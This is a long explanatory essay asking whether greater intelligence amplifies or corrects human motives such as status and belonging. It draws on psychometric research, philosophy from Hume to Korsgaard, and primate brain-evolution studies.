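# Does greater intelligence amplify and entrench human motives rather than transcend them?

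## What does it mean to say that intelligence serves human motives?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how intelligence relates to what people want. On one view, intelligence makes people better at getting what they already want, above all status, advantage and acceptance by a group, and better at finding respectable reasons for wanting it. Writers who hold this view often draw on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. On the opposing view, people who think well can notice a motive, ask whether it should guide them, and sometimes change it.

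"Intelligence serves motives" can mean only that thinking finds ways to reach goals. It can also mean that clever people are more biased than others, or that they are harder to talk out of a convenient opinion. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

### Intelligence and what the tests leave out

The most quoted definition of intelligence comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 academics. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Psychologists measure it with tests that range from vocabulary to pattern puzzles. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) explains that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. A single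 statistical factor, called general intelligence or *g*, accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores when a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests. The cause of *g* is still unknown, but the scores are stable. Scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about age 80 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one).

"Cognitive ability" is the more careful name for what these tests and their substitutes measure. One common substitute is a short test of numeracy, the ability and readiness to reason with quantities. A high score on any of these tests shows how well someone can work towards an answer, but it does not show which answer they would like to reach. Gottfredson notes that intelligence tests do not measure character or personality and were not designed to.

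Knowledge and ability overlap but are not the same. Deary and colleagues distinguish crystallised intelligence, the recall of learned material such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, which is used to solve new problems and declines earlier in life. Someone defending an opinion draws on both knowledge of facts and skill in arranging them. Wisdom, in the ordinary sense of good judgement about what is worth wanting and how to live, is different from both, so a successful swindler may have plenty of ability but very little wisdom.

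Intelligence is harder to distinguish from rationality. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, distinguish epistemic rationality (holding beliefs that the evidence supports) from instrumental rationality (making decisions that satisfy one's goals). Instrumental rationality takes the goals as given, so a person could be perfectly rational in this sense while pursuing something petty.

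The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" for the failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009), he blamed it on a habit of thinking in whatever way takes the least effort, and on gaps in "mindware", the rules of probability, logic and scientific inference that people have to learn. He put the correlations between IQ and rational thinking at only 0.20 to 0.35.

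Later estimates are higher. Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 people several tests of each kind and, after correcting for measurement error, found a correlation of 0.54, which still leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unexplained. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports a stronger result by Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh. In data from 1,570 twins, Bates found that one general factor accounted for scores on both ability tests and a test of rational thinking.

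But these newer figures come from puzzles about probability, logic and arithmetic, and people have no personal stake in the answers. Myside bias, the tendency to find, produce and judge evidence in favour of one's existing opinion, may be related to intelligence differently. Burgoyne and colleagues cite work by Stanovich and others in which it did not correlate with cognitive ability. So even if Bates is right that rationality on puzzles is the same thing as intelligence, we don't yet know whether intelligence protects people from bias when they want a particular answer.

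Reflection means deliberately examining one's own beliefs, reasons or motives. The word refers here to the activity, not the ability to do it well. The usual measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, though ten cents comes to mind first.

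Critics have argued that the reflection test is really a test of mathematics. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, brought critics and defenders together to test this claim with 4,407 participants. Scores correlated at 0.75 with scores on ordinary mathematics problems, but the reflection test better predicted people's beliefs, their choices about risk and delay, and their answers to trick questions that involved no mathematics. When the researchers told participants which items they had missed and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 out of eight to 3.9. It seems that some people could have solved the problems they missed but had not stopped to check their answers.

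Still, the test is a rough measure. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), people thought aloud while answering a verbal version. Most who answered correctly had consciously and deliberately reconsidered, but some had not, and others reconsidered and still chose the tempting wrong answer. Scores also correlate strongly with ability (0.62 in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, 2026), so when a study finds that high scorers are less biased, it is hard to tell whether reflection or ability explains the difference. The ability to notice an arithmetic mistake is also very different from the ability to notice one's own desire to look good.

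### Belonging, status and self-interest

A motive is a state that moves a person towards some outcome, whether or not the person is aware of it. For example, someone who sincerely believes she is defending a principle may also be defending her rank without realizing it.

Psychologists have argued in detail that two of the motives at issue, belonging and status, are basic. The standard work on belonging is *The Need to Belong* (1995), in which Baumeister and Leary hypothesized that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. They set out nine criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Among other things, it should operate in almost any circumstances, direct thought and emotion, cause lasting harm when thwarted, appear in all people, and not derive from some other motive. They also said their hypothesis would be refuted if, for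 example, many people were found to live happy, healthy lives in isolation.

Some of Baumeister and Leary's most telling evidence shows how little it takes to create a group. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted participants into categories on a nearly arbitrary basis, expecting to find no favouritism. They planned to add factors one at a time until it appeared, but participants gave larger rewards to members of their own category from the start. Other researchers got the same result when they assigned people to groups by open lottery, and Baumeister and Leary conclude that expected personal gain does not explain the favouritism. They acknowledge that the evidence on how people resist the end of relationships is weaker, because researchers cannot run experiments on divorce. In *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, Leary and Gabriel (2022) trace later interest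 in the subject to Baumeister and Leary's article.

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. It distinguishes status from power, which rests on control of resources or punishments. A boss who got the job through nepotism can have power without status. Status also differs from belonging, since a group may like someone without looking up to them.

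Their review finds that people with more status report greater well-being, and that the link holds when researchers control for how accepted people feel. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected was associated with greater well-being in every region. When business students moved from their classes into jobs, their well-being rose or fell with their standing. People also give up some affection to pursue respect. For instance, they refuse to ask for help, although asking tends to make others like them.

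Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Several well-known lists of basic motives leave status out, and Leary, co-author of the work on belonging, and other colleagues have argued that people seek status in order to be accepted. Much of the evidence is correlational, so cheerfulness may bring respect rather than the reverse. The measure of respect in the 123-country survey also included feeling proud of something, which is not quite the same as being respected. Anderson and colleagues make a strong case that people nearly everywhere care about status and a weaker case that this desire can't be reduced to other motives, but the first claim is enough for the question of what intelligence does to motives.

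Baumeister and Leary expect the drive for new relationships to subside once a person has enough of them, but people can't all satisfy their desire for status at once. In an experiment with 226 people, *Striving for superiority* found that participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it equally.

Self-interest here means the wish for one's own material advantage, such as money, goods, safety or a job. If satisfying any desire counted as self-interest, a man who gave away his savings would be self-interested because he wanted to give them away, and the word would no longer exclude anything. In the narrow sense, self-interest can conflict with belonging, as it does when someone loses pay by joining a strike.

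### Five claims

Baumeister and Leary's criteria require a basic motive to direct thought. They reason that intelligent thought, as the most important human adaptation, will probably concentrate on matters of basic concern. If belonging and status are basic motives in their sense, some human thinking serves them almost by definition, but it does not follow that clever people's thinking serves these motives more.

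The *service claim* is that reasoning finds ways to achieve goals that it did not set. It applies to everyone, whatever their ability. The *amplification claim* is that a motive affects belief or conduct more in people of higher ability. The *independence claim* is that the effect is the same at every level of ability, and the *correction claim* is that ability or reflection reduces it. Only one of the last three claims can be true for a given motive, task and measure of ability, but different claims might be true for different tasks. For example, ability could weaken the effect of self-interest on a financial forecast and strengthen the effect of the desire to belong on a political opinion.

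The *entrenchment claim* is that people of higher ability are harder to move from beliefs and aims that suit their motives. A person may lean only slightly towards a convenient belief and still refuse to give it up.

The service claim can be true while the amplification claim is false. Suppose two sales managers want the same promotion, and neither reasoned their way into wanting it. The less intelligent one pads his figures. The more intelligent one sees that an auditor will check, so she submits accurate figures and a better plan. Reasoning served ambition in both cases, but ambition distorted only the less intelligent manager's report, which is the opposite of amplification. If both had padded their figures by the same amount, the service claim would still hold, and so would independence.

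Her ambition still got her further, as a defender of amplification might point out. But finding better means to one's goals is close to what "intelligence" means, so no experiment is needed to show that able people tend to do it. The amplification claim is worth testing only if it also means that motives sway what able people believe or do more than they sway other people.

### What each claim predicts

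A hypothetical experiment shows how to measure the difference. Researchers show people small tables of results about a disputed policy and ask which of four conclusions the figures support. On half the items, called congruent, the correct answer agrees with what the participant or the participant's group believes. On the other half, called incongruent, it contradicts that belief. Lower-ability participants get 50% of the congruent items right and 40% of the incongruent ones. Higher-ability participants get 80% of the congruent items right, and the interpretation depends on their score on the incongruent ones.

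| Group | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap in points | Interaction (*b*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability, in every case | 50% | 40% | 10 | |
| Higher ability, if amplification is true | 80% | 45% | 35 | +25 |
| Higher ability, if independence is true | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| Higher ability, if correction is true | 80% | 78% | 2 | −8 |

Researchers usually write this as a regression, an equation that predicts accuracy from several things at once:

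Accuracy = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × Ability + *b*₂ × Congruent + *b*₃ × (Ability × Congruent)

Ability is 0 for the lower group and 1 for the higher. Congruent is 0 for incongruent items and 1 for congruent ones. *b*₀ is 40, the lower group's score on incongruent items, and *b*₂ is 10, the lower group's gap. *b*₁ is the higher group's advantage on incongruent items, which is 5, 30 or 38 points depending on the case. The interaction term, *b*₃, is the higher group's gap minus the lower group's gap. It measures how much more (or less) the higher group's scores depend on whether an answer suits them. Under amplification it is 35 − 10 = 25.

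Able people do better on both kinds of item in all three cases. Under independence, they beat the lower group by 30 points on each kind, and they do better on items that contradict their beliefs (70%) than the lower group does on items that support its beliefs (50%). Greater accuracy among able people therefore does not show that ability corrects for motives. Nor does bias among them show amplification, since they have a gap in every row. Telling the claims apart requires comparing the two groups' gaps.

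That comparison is easy to get wrong. With two ability groups of equal size and similar spread, the standard error of *b*₃ (its statistical uncertainty) is twice that of the average gap, so a study large enough to detect a bias may be too small to tell whether the bias varies with ability. The result also depends on the scale. The independence row shows equal gaps in percentage points, but congruence multiplies the lower group's odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by 1.5 and the higher group's by about 1.7, which looks like mild amplification. Very easy items can also hide a gap, because a group that gets nearly everything right has little room to show one.

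Testing for entrenchment requires a second measurement. Researchers would take people of different ability who hold the same belief with the same confidence, give them the same evidence against it, check that everyone understands the evidence, and then measure their beliefs again. Smaller revisions among able people would suggest entrenchment but not establish it, because those people may also know of other studies or have found a real flaw in this one. A better design adds evidence of equal quality that supports the belief. Able people who discount both kinds equally are merely cautious, while those who discount only the opposing evidence are entrenched. Aims are harder to test this way because, although figures can contradict a belief about a policy, it is not obvious what could contradict a wish for status.

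## Can reason choose ends, or only means?

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether reasoning can show people that a wish is mistaken, or only how to get what they already want.

A city official has championed a new tram line for three years. He believes he supports it because it will shorten journeys from the poorer districts. He then rereads his old memos and sees that he opposed the line until a newspaper named it after him. Since the line got his name, he has found a flaw in every unfavourable estimate and in none of the favourable ones. He concludes that vanity explains his support.

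This suggests that he would have believed in the line even if it were a bad idea, so he has reason to check the estimates again, though the line may still be a good idea. Philosophers dispute whether his reasoning can do anything about his vanity, and what would motivate him if he gave up the line.

### Reasoning in the service of desire

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described deliberation as a succession of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, and the will as the last appetite before the act. When the official thinks of the families who would lose their homes, he is inclined to withdraw. Then he pictures the headlines and is inclined to press on. If he signs the contract at that moment, he acts from fear of ridicule, and on Hobbes's account no separate faculty chose between the two inclinations.

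Hobbes called thoughts the "scouts, and spies" of the desires. He also believed that differences in wit, meaning how quickly and steadily people think, come from the passions, above all the desire for power. He counted riches, knowledge and honour as kinds of power, and thought that someone indifferent to all of them might be harmless but could not have much imagination or judgement. He argued that if the cause lay in the brain and the sense organs, people would differ as much in sight and hearing as they do in wit. This argument is weak because brains might vary more than eyes do. But his idea reverses the usual order of cause and effect. If ambition makes people clever, then clever people will tend to be ambitious even if cleverness does nothing to strengthen ambition.

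Hobbes wrote that one kind of vainglory, in which people pretend to abilities they know they lack, is most common in young men, and that age and employment often correct it.

David Hume offered an argument where Hobbes had offered an image. It appears in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning gives people only beliefs, either about how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or about matters of fact, especially causes and effects.
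2. A belief does not move anyone to act unless the person also wants or dislikes something that the belief concerns.
3. So reasoning alone does not move anyone to act.

Hume defends the second premise with examples, such as a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. Without some such purpose, the total would not matter to him. In general, learning that one thing causes another cannot concern someone who is indifferent to both. Hume also argues that only an impulse can resist an impulse, so if reasoning cannot produce one, it cannot hold one back either. This is the context of his famous remark that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

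When the official discovers that he is vain, he gains a belief. If Hume is right, that belief will not change his conduct unless he minds being vain or minds something that vanity has led him to do.

Hume also argued that a desire cannot be mistaken. A belief represents the world and can misrepresent it, but Hume thought a passion represents nothing. He wrote that his anger no more refers to another object than his height does. This goes too far, since people are usually angry with someone about something. Later Humeans put the point better by saying that a belief is wrong if it does not match the world, but a desire is not wrong merely because the world has not satisfied it.

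Hume allowed that people can call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a false belief that something exists, or if the person who has it chooses means that will not work. Even then, strictly speaking, the mistake is in the belief. Where there is no such mistake, he saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or in choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease. He listed benevolence and kindness to children among the basic human instincts. So his argument supports the claim that reasoning serves desires, but not the claim that those desires are mainly for status or advantage.

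The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer considered the intellect even more dependent. "The will is the heat, the intellect the light," he wrote in *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness*. By "will" he meant a blind striving that underlies the whole person and produces the intellect only late. In the same chapter he observed that people can have a wish for years without admitting it to themselves, because it would damage their good opinion of themselves. They may discover it only when it comes true and they notice they are glad, as an heir might when a relative dies. The official might have learned about his vanity earlier from his pleasure at seeing his name in the paper. Schopenhauer's metaphysics does not follow from such observations, but many people will recognise what he describes.

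The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave Hume's position its most influential modern form in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motives the person already has. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His belief explains why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, but he has no reason to do so.

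Williams counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation. People can plan to satisfy several desires in turn, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or decide what would count as an entertaining evening. They can also imagine an outcome in detail and find that they no longer want it, or that they want something new. The motives they start from need not be selfish, and include loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as appetites.

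What he rejected was the idea of a reason with no connection to any of this. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams's argument against the family has these steps:

1. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for Owen to enlist for that reason.
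2. Nothing can explain his enlisting unless it motivates him, so he would first have to come to believe that family honour is a reason.
3. For the family to be right, he would have to reach this belief, and the new motive that comes with it, by deliberating correctly.
4. But he has no existing motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, the reason would be an internal one after all.

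Williams concluded that claims about "external" reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. The family can say that things would be better if Owen enlisted, but to call him irrational is bluff. If the official deliberated as well as anyone could and still cared only about seeing his name on the trams, then by Williams's account we could call him selfish or inconsiderate but not irrational. Williams would also have to grant that the official's vanity gave him a reason to build the line.

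### Arguments that people can reason their way to an end

An older, opposing tradition holds that reason and passion conflict and that reason deserves to win. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces this view at least as far back as Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Plato argued that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. A thirsty man who refuses to drink is both drawn to the water and held back from it, so he must have at least two parts. Plato called the part that holds him back reason. He added a third part, spirit, the source of anger and the love of honour, and the official's vanity would belong there.

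A Humean can agree that the thirsty man is divided, but explain this as a conflict between two desires, to drink and to stay well, neither of which comes from reason. Plato gave the reasoning part of the soul its own desires, for truth and for the good of the whole soul, so he is closer to Hume than the usual contrast suggests. They still disagree about whether anyone who reasons well must have those desires.

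Immanuel Kant, writing in the 1780s, thought that reason can choose ends. He denied Hume's first premise, because he believed that reasoning produces requirements as well as beliefs about ideas and facts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen* (1998), Kant held that knowing something is the right thing to do is enough to give me a reason to do it. To find out what is right, a person asks whether everyone could act on the same principle. The official's principle is to tell the public that a scheme is for their benefit when he backs it for the sake of admiration. If every official did this, nobody would believe such assurances, and he would lose the trust he relies on.

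Kant illustrated the power of this kind of reasoning with the example of a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against someone honest. The man may not know what he would do, but Kant thought he would have to admit that he *could* refuse, however much he loved life.

He was much less confident about how often people act from duty. Even after the strictest self-examination, he wrote, people cannot be sure that a hidden self-love was not the real cause of what they did. If the official cancels the line and announces why, he may only want to be admired for his honesty instead of for what he builds.

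Humeans reply that Kant's test gives the official another belief, that not everyone could act as he does. If he does not care about that, it is hard to see why the belief would move him. If it does move him, perhaps he already cared about honesty or fairness.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked Hume's second premise instead, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, quotes the central passage and traces its influence on other philosophers. One of them, Philippa Foot, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. Humeans say that he must have a present desire to avoid tomorrow's hunger. Nagel agreed that he has one, but only in the sense that we say he "wants" to avoid hunger because the thought of it moved him to go shopping. If the desire is nothing more than that, it cannot explain why the thought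 moved him.

Nagel concluded that facts about someone's future can motivate him without an earlier desire, because he sees the present as one time among others. He can also see himself as one person among others who are just as real, and then their interests give him reasons too. Peter Singer's claim that reasoning widens people's concern for others relies on a similar step. The official would come to see that his embarrassment over cancelling the line matters no more than anyone else's, and much less than a family's home.

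Pigden thinks Nagel's argument proves far less than this. Even if "he wants to avoid hunger" follows from "he went shopping to avoid hunger", the desire may still have been one of the causes of his going. "A stone broke the window" implies that there was a stone, and the stone was still a cause. At most, according to Pigden, Nagel has refuted one rather silly argument for Hume's view. A Humean can say that nearly everyone has a standing concern for their own future, and that this is why people go shopping to avoid being hungry tomorrow.

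The step to altruism is even more doubtful, because I will feel my own hunger tomorrow but will never feel another person's. A person may fully accept that others are real and still not care about them, and a Humean would call that callous but not irrational. Nagel later gave up his claim that the only acceptable reasons are those that apply equally to everyone.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, challenged Hume in another way in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one in pain, and that he will hate it when it comes. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational,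 because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. If Parfit was right, Hume's list of exceptions is incomplete, because a desire can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake.

Humeans can point out that the man's desires probably conflict. When Tuesday arrives he will wish he had chosen differently, and if he cares about that now, he has a motive to change. If he does not care, and none of his other desires bears on the matter, a consistent Humean has to call him very strange and unlucky, but not irrational. Many people find that hard to accept, and it is probably the most uncomfortable consequence of Hume's view. But nobody has met such a man, so our sense that he must be making a mistake may come from the difficulty of imagining him.

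The official has a milder version of the pattern. He worries about burdens on people who write to the newspapers and disregards equal burdens on people who don't. Parfit would call that distinction arbitrary and therefore irrational. A Humean would fault it only if it conflicted with something else the official cares about, as it would in most real people.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argued that Humeans cannot start from the doubt that pure reasoning about ends could move anyone, because it depends on a prior doubt about whether there are any rational principles concerning ends. If there are, a rational person is someone whom they can move. A person they fail to move would not count against them, just as a patient who wants to recover but refuses his medicine does not disprove reasoning about means. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*,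 identifies the classic form of the prior doubt with Hume's claim that desires determine our ends. Hubin (1999), a Humean, replied in *What's special about humeanism* that Humeanism still connects reasons to motivation in a way that its rivals cannot. This is appealing because, if people's reasons depend on what they care about, it is easy to see why those reasons move them.

Korsgaard's argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question, because someone still has to produce the principles. She later tried to do so. She argued that animals simply act on their desires, but human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. The strength of the desire does not answer that question, so people need a principle that they can regard as their own law. The principle they choose expresses their "practical identity", the description under which they value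 themselves and find their lives worth living. They are obliged not to do what that identity rules out. For example, if an official who values himself as a public servant knowingly kept spending public money on his own reputation, he would cease to be a public servant in his own eyes.

She acknowledged that this does not yet establish morality. A person might identify with a nation, a family or his own interests, so she needed a further argument that everyone must value humanity as such. Without that argument, a person who reflects on a motive may end up endorsing it. If the official values himself above all as a man who gets things built, he can recognize his vanity and approve of it. Someone whose identity is tied to a party or a church can likewise approve of the wish to belong.

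Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked why a reflective person has to decide anything. Perhaps people could notice their desires and let the strongest win. Humeans can add that the approval Korsgaard describes looks a lot like another passion. She would answer that people cannot see it that way while deciding what to do, because it seems to them that *they* choose which desire to act on. This fairly describes how deliberation feels, but it does not explain what produces the choice.

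### Hume's calm passions and the judgement of others

Hume's view leaves more room for self-control than the remark about slavery suggests. He knew that people often resist a violent passion and say afterwards that reason won. He thought they had instead followed a calm passion, such as benevolence or the love of life, which can direct a person's conduct while producing little feeling. Reasoning is calm too, so people confuse the two. He took strength of mind to be the habit of letting the calm passions prevail. The official may feel his vanity keenly and his concern for the passengers hardly at all, but he may still act on that concern in the morning.

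People can also correct their feelings about themselves and others. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume noted that sympathy fades with distance, so if everyone judged characters only from their own position, they could hardly talk to one another. They therefore adopt "steady and general" points of view. A man may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, the hero of Roman history, without thinking the servant more admirable, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if he knew him equally well. The official can similarly ask what he would think of a colleague in another city who had behaved as he has. Hume thought such correction had limits, since people sometimes change what they say and go on feeling as before.

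Korsgaard objects to Hume with the case of a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer discovers a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily suppress it. She disapproves of doing so, but she has read Hume and knows that her disapproval comes from the harm such acts *usually* do. This one would remain secret and do only good. As she reflects, she trusts her scruple less. The case also bears on what to expect from reflection in general, because a lawyer who stood to inherit the money herself could argue in the same way, and being cleverer might improve her argument.

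Adam Smith, Hume's friend, developed the idea of a general point of view in his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see it. This helps to separate the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it, which are easy to confuse. A vain man enjoys applause for things he has not done. The official wants to deserve his reputation as well as have it, or he would not have minded what he found in his memos.

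Smith imagined a man in Europe who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had killed a hundred million people in China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing those people to save his finger. Smith attributed this to reason and conscience, but he traced the force of conscience to a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters. So even the impartial spectator, Smith's figure for conscience, relies on a passion related to the desire for status. Smith also warned that people tend not to consult the spectator when they most need to, because in the heat of action they attend only to what they want, and afterwards they would rather not examine what they did.

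The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the same kind of inner conflict without appealing to a spectator. His 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* argues that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want the drug but also want this craving not to govern what he does. Frankfurt called someone with no preference about which desire moves him a "wanton", and thought he was not fully a person. The official wants admiration, but he also wants that desire to have no influence on his decisions about trams.

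Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that being about another desire gives it no special authority. It may even come from the motive it opposes. The official, for example, may want to be free of vanity because he finds vain people ridiculous and would hate to be one. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same problem. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves to a desire so decisively that no further question arises, but they can commit themselves just as decisively to bad desires.

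I think the objection refutes the claim that second-order desires carry authority, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. If the official dislikes his vanity enough, he may hand the decision to a colleague, and it makes no difference to the passengers whether his dislike carries authority or is merely strong.

### Three effects of reflection

Reflection can remove a false belief on which a desire rests. Hume's example is a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious and stops wanting it when he learns that it is not. If the official found out that hardly anyone in the city knows whose name is on the line, he would stop wanting the line as a route to fame. He would still want fame, though, and might start planning a bridge. Removing a false belief tends to redirect a basic motive rather than remove it.

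Reason can also set one desire against another. By noticing his vanity, the official brings it into conflict with his wish to be honest and his concern for the people in the poorer districts. Until he reread the memos, these desires had all seemed to favor the same course of action. He can act differently while still being vain, as long as the other desires are stronger once he sees that he has to choose.

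Reflection might create a new desire with the help of an earlier motive or disposition, or through reasoning alone. Humeans accept only the first possibility. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume wrote that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a suitable object for it exists, and Williams allowed for new desires that come from imagination. Kant and Nagel thought that reasoning alone could create a new desire.

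Suppose the official visits a street that the line would demolish and comes away wanting to save it. A Humean will say the official was already disposed to care about people in trouble. Nagel would say the official recognised a reason that had been there all along. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between these explanations, since Humeans can always suggest some earlier disposition. But both expect that the visit might change what the official does.

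A Humean can therefore accept that reflection removes false beliefs and sets desires against each other, and either effect could be enough to make the official drop the line. Hume's second premise is compatible with the correction claim, and it does not establish the amplification claim, because it implies nothing about differences in ability. It allows that a very clever official might use her skill either to find the error in her favourite estimate or to explain it away.

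Even if Kant is right that people can set ends by reasoning, that wouldn't establish the correction claim either, because clever people may not do it more often than others. Only evidence about conduct could show whether professional ethicists do.

Hume's view supports the entrenchment claim even less. He wrote that as soon as people perceive that a supposition is false, their passions yield "without any opposition". If he is right, entrenchment must happen before that point, through whatever kept the official from noticing for three years that he found flaws only in the estimates he disliked.

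## Did human intelligence evolve to win status and allies?

Hume thought that reasoning serves desires, but he had no theory of how human beings came to have either. Several evolutionary theorists do. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The human brain grew because cleverer individuals dealt better with other members of their group.
2. They did so mainly by outwitting rivals and winning allies.
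3. Human reasoning, including the mistakes people make about themselves, still works as a tool for those purposes.
4. So status and allies are what people are really after, whatever they say they want.

Few of these theorists defend all four steps. The early steps depend on evidence about primate brains, and the last on what motivates people today.

### Group life, food and the size of the brain

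Nicholas Humphrey, a British psychologist, set out the social account in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where food was abundant and they seemed to do little except eat, sleep and play. Yet apes can solve difficult puzzles in laboratories. Humphrey suggested that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. He compared this to chess, because each player has to plan against an opponent who is also planning. But he thought the main function of intelligence was to hold the group together, because young apes need years of protection while they learn from their elders, and every member has something to lose if the group breaks up.

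Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten put more weight on competition in their collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), named after the Renaissance writer who advised princes to use deceit when it was useful. In one of their field observations, a young baboon came upon an adult female digging up an edible root. He looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female off, and he ate the root. He may have foreseen what his mother would think, or he may just have learned that screaming next to someone with food tends to get him the food.

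In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera (sets of closely related species). In those that lived in larger groups, the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, was larger relative to the rest of the brain. Its relative size showed no such relation to the share of fruit in their diet.

Alex DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that Dunbar's graphs convinced her as a student, but she later challenged them. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared 144 species, correcting for body size and shared ancestry, and found that diet predicted brain size but their measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin. They were more cautious about humans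 in TheScienceBreaker, where they suggested only that diet may have mattered at least as much as social life, since hunting and cooking also take intelligence.

The disagreement arises partly because Dunbar measured the neocortex and DeCasien measured the whole brain. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* analysed both. Group size and fruit-eating each predicted the size of the whole brain, but only group size and the size of the rest of the brain predicted the size of the neocortex.

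Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, also found evidence for both influences, using a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Species that moved to more complex social systems evolved relatively larger brains, while those that switched to eating leaves evolved relatively smaller ones, perhaps because a large gut uses energy that the brain would otherwise get. Contrary to Dunbar's theory, larger groups went with very slightly smaller brains, a result that came from the lemurs and their relatives.

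Comparisons like these cannot show what caused what. Life in large groups may favour large brains, or animals may have evolved larger brains to find fruit and then become able to live in large groups. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) instead tested the behaviour of 96 lemurs from six species. Lemurs from species with larger groups were better at taking food when a human competitor was not looking, but no better at a task with no social element. So group life may sharpen social skills without producing the all-purpose intelligence that Humphrey wanted to explain.

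*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) used a mathematical model to investigate what caused human brains to reach their present size. In the model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn skills that help her obtain more. She may use these skills alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mixture of these challenges that would make brains and bodies evolve to the size of modern women's. The best fit was 60% solitary struggle with nature, 30% cooperation against nature and 10% competition between groups. It included no competition between individuals, the challenge central to the Machiavellian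 hypothesis. Cooperation made brains smaller, because partners could rely on each other's skills.

This result counts against rivalry as the cause of brain growth, but less than it seems to. Skills in the model only help obtain energy, so a woman whose cunning won her a powerful friend or a better mate, but no extra food, would gain nothing. The model also fits the fossils unevenly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report that a later version produces the right adult brain sizes for six human species, but has one of them, *Homo heidelbergensis*, reach its full brain size about a million years too early.

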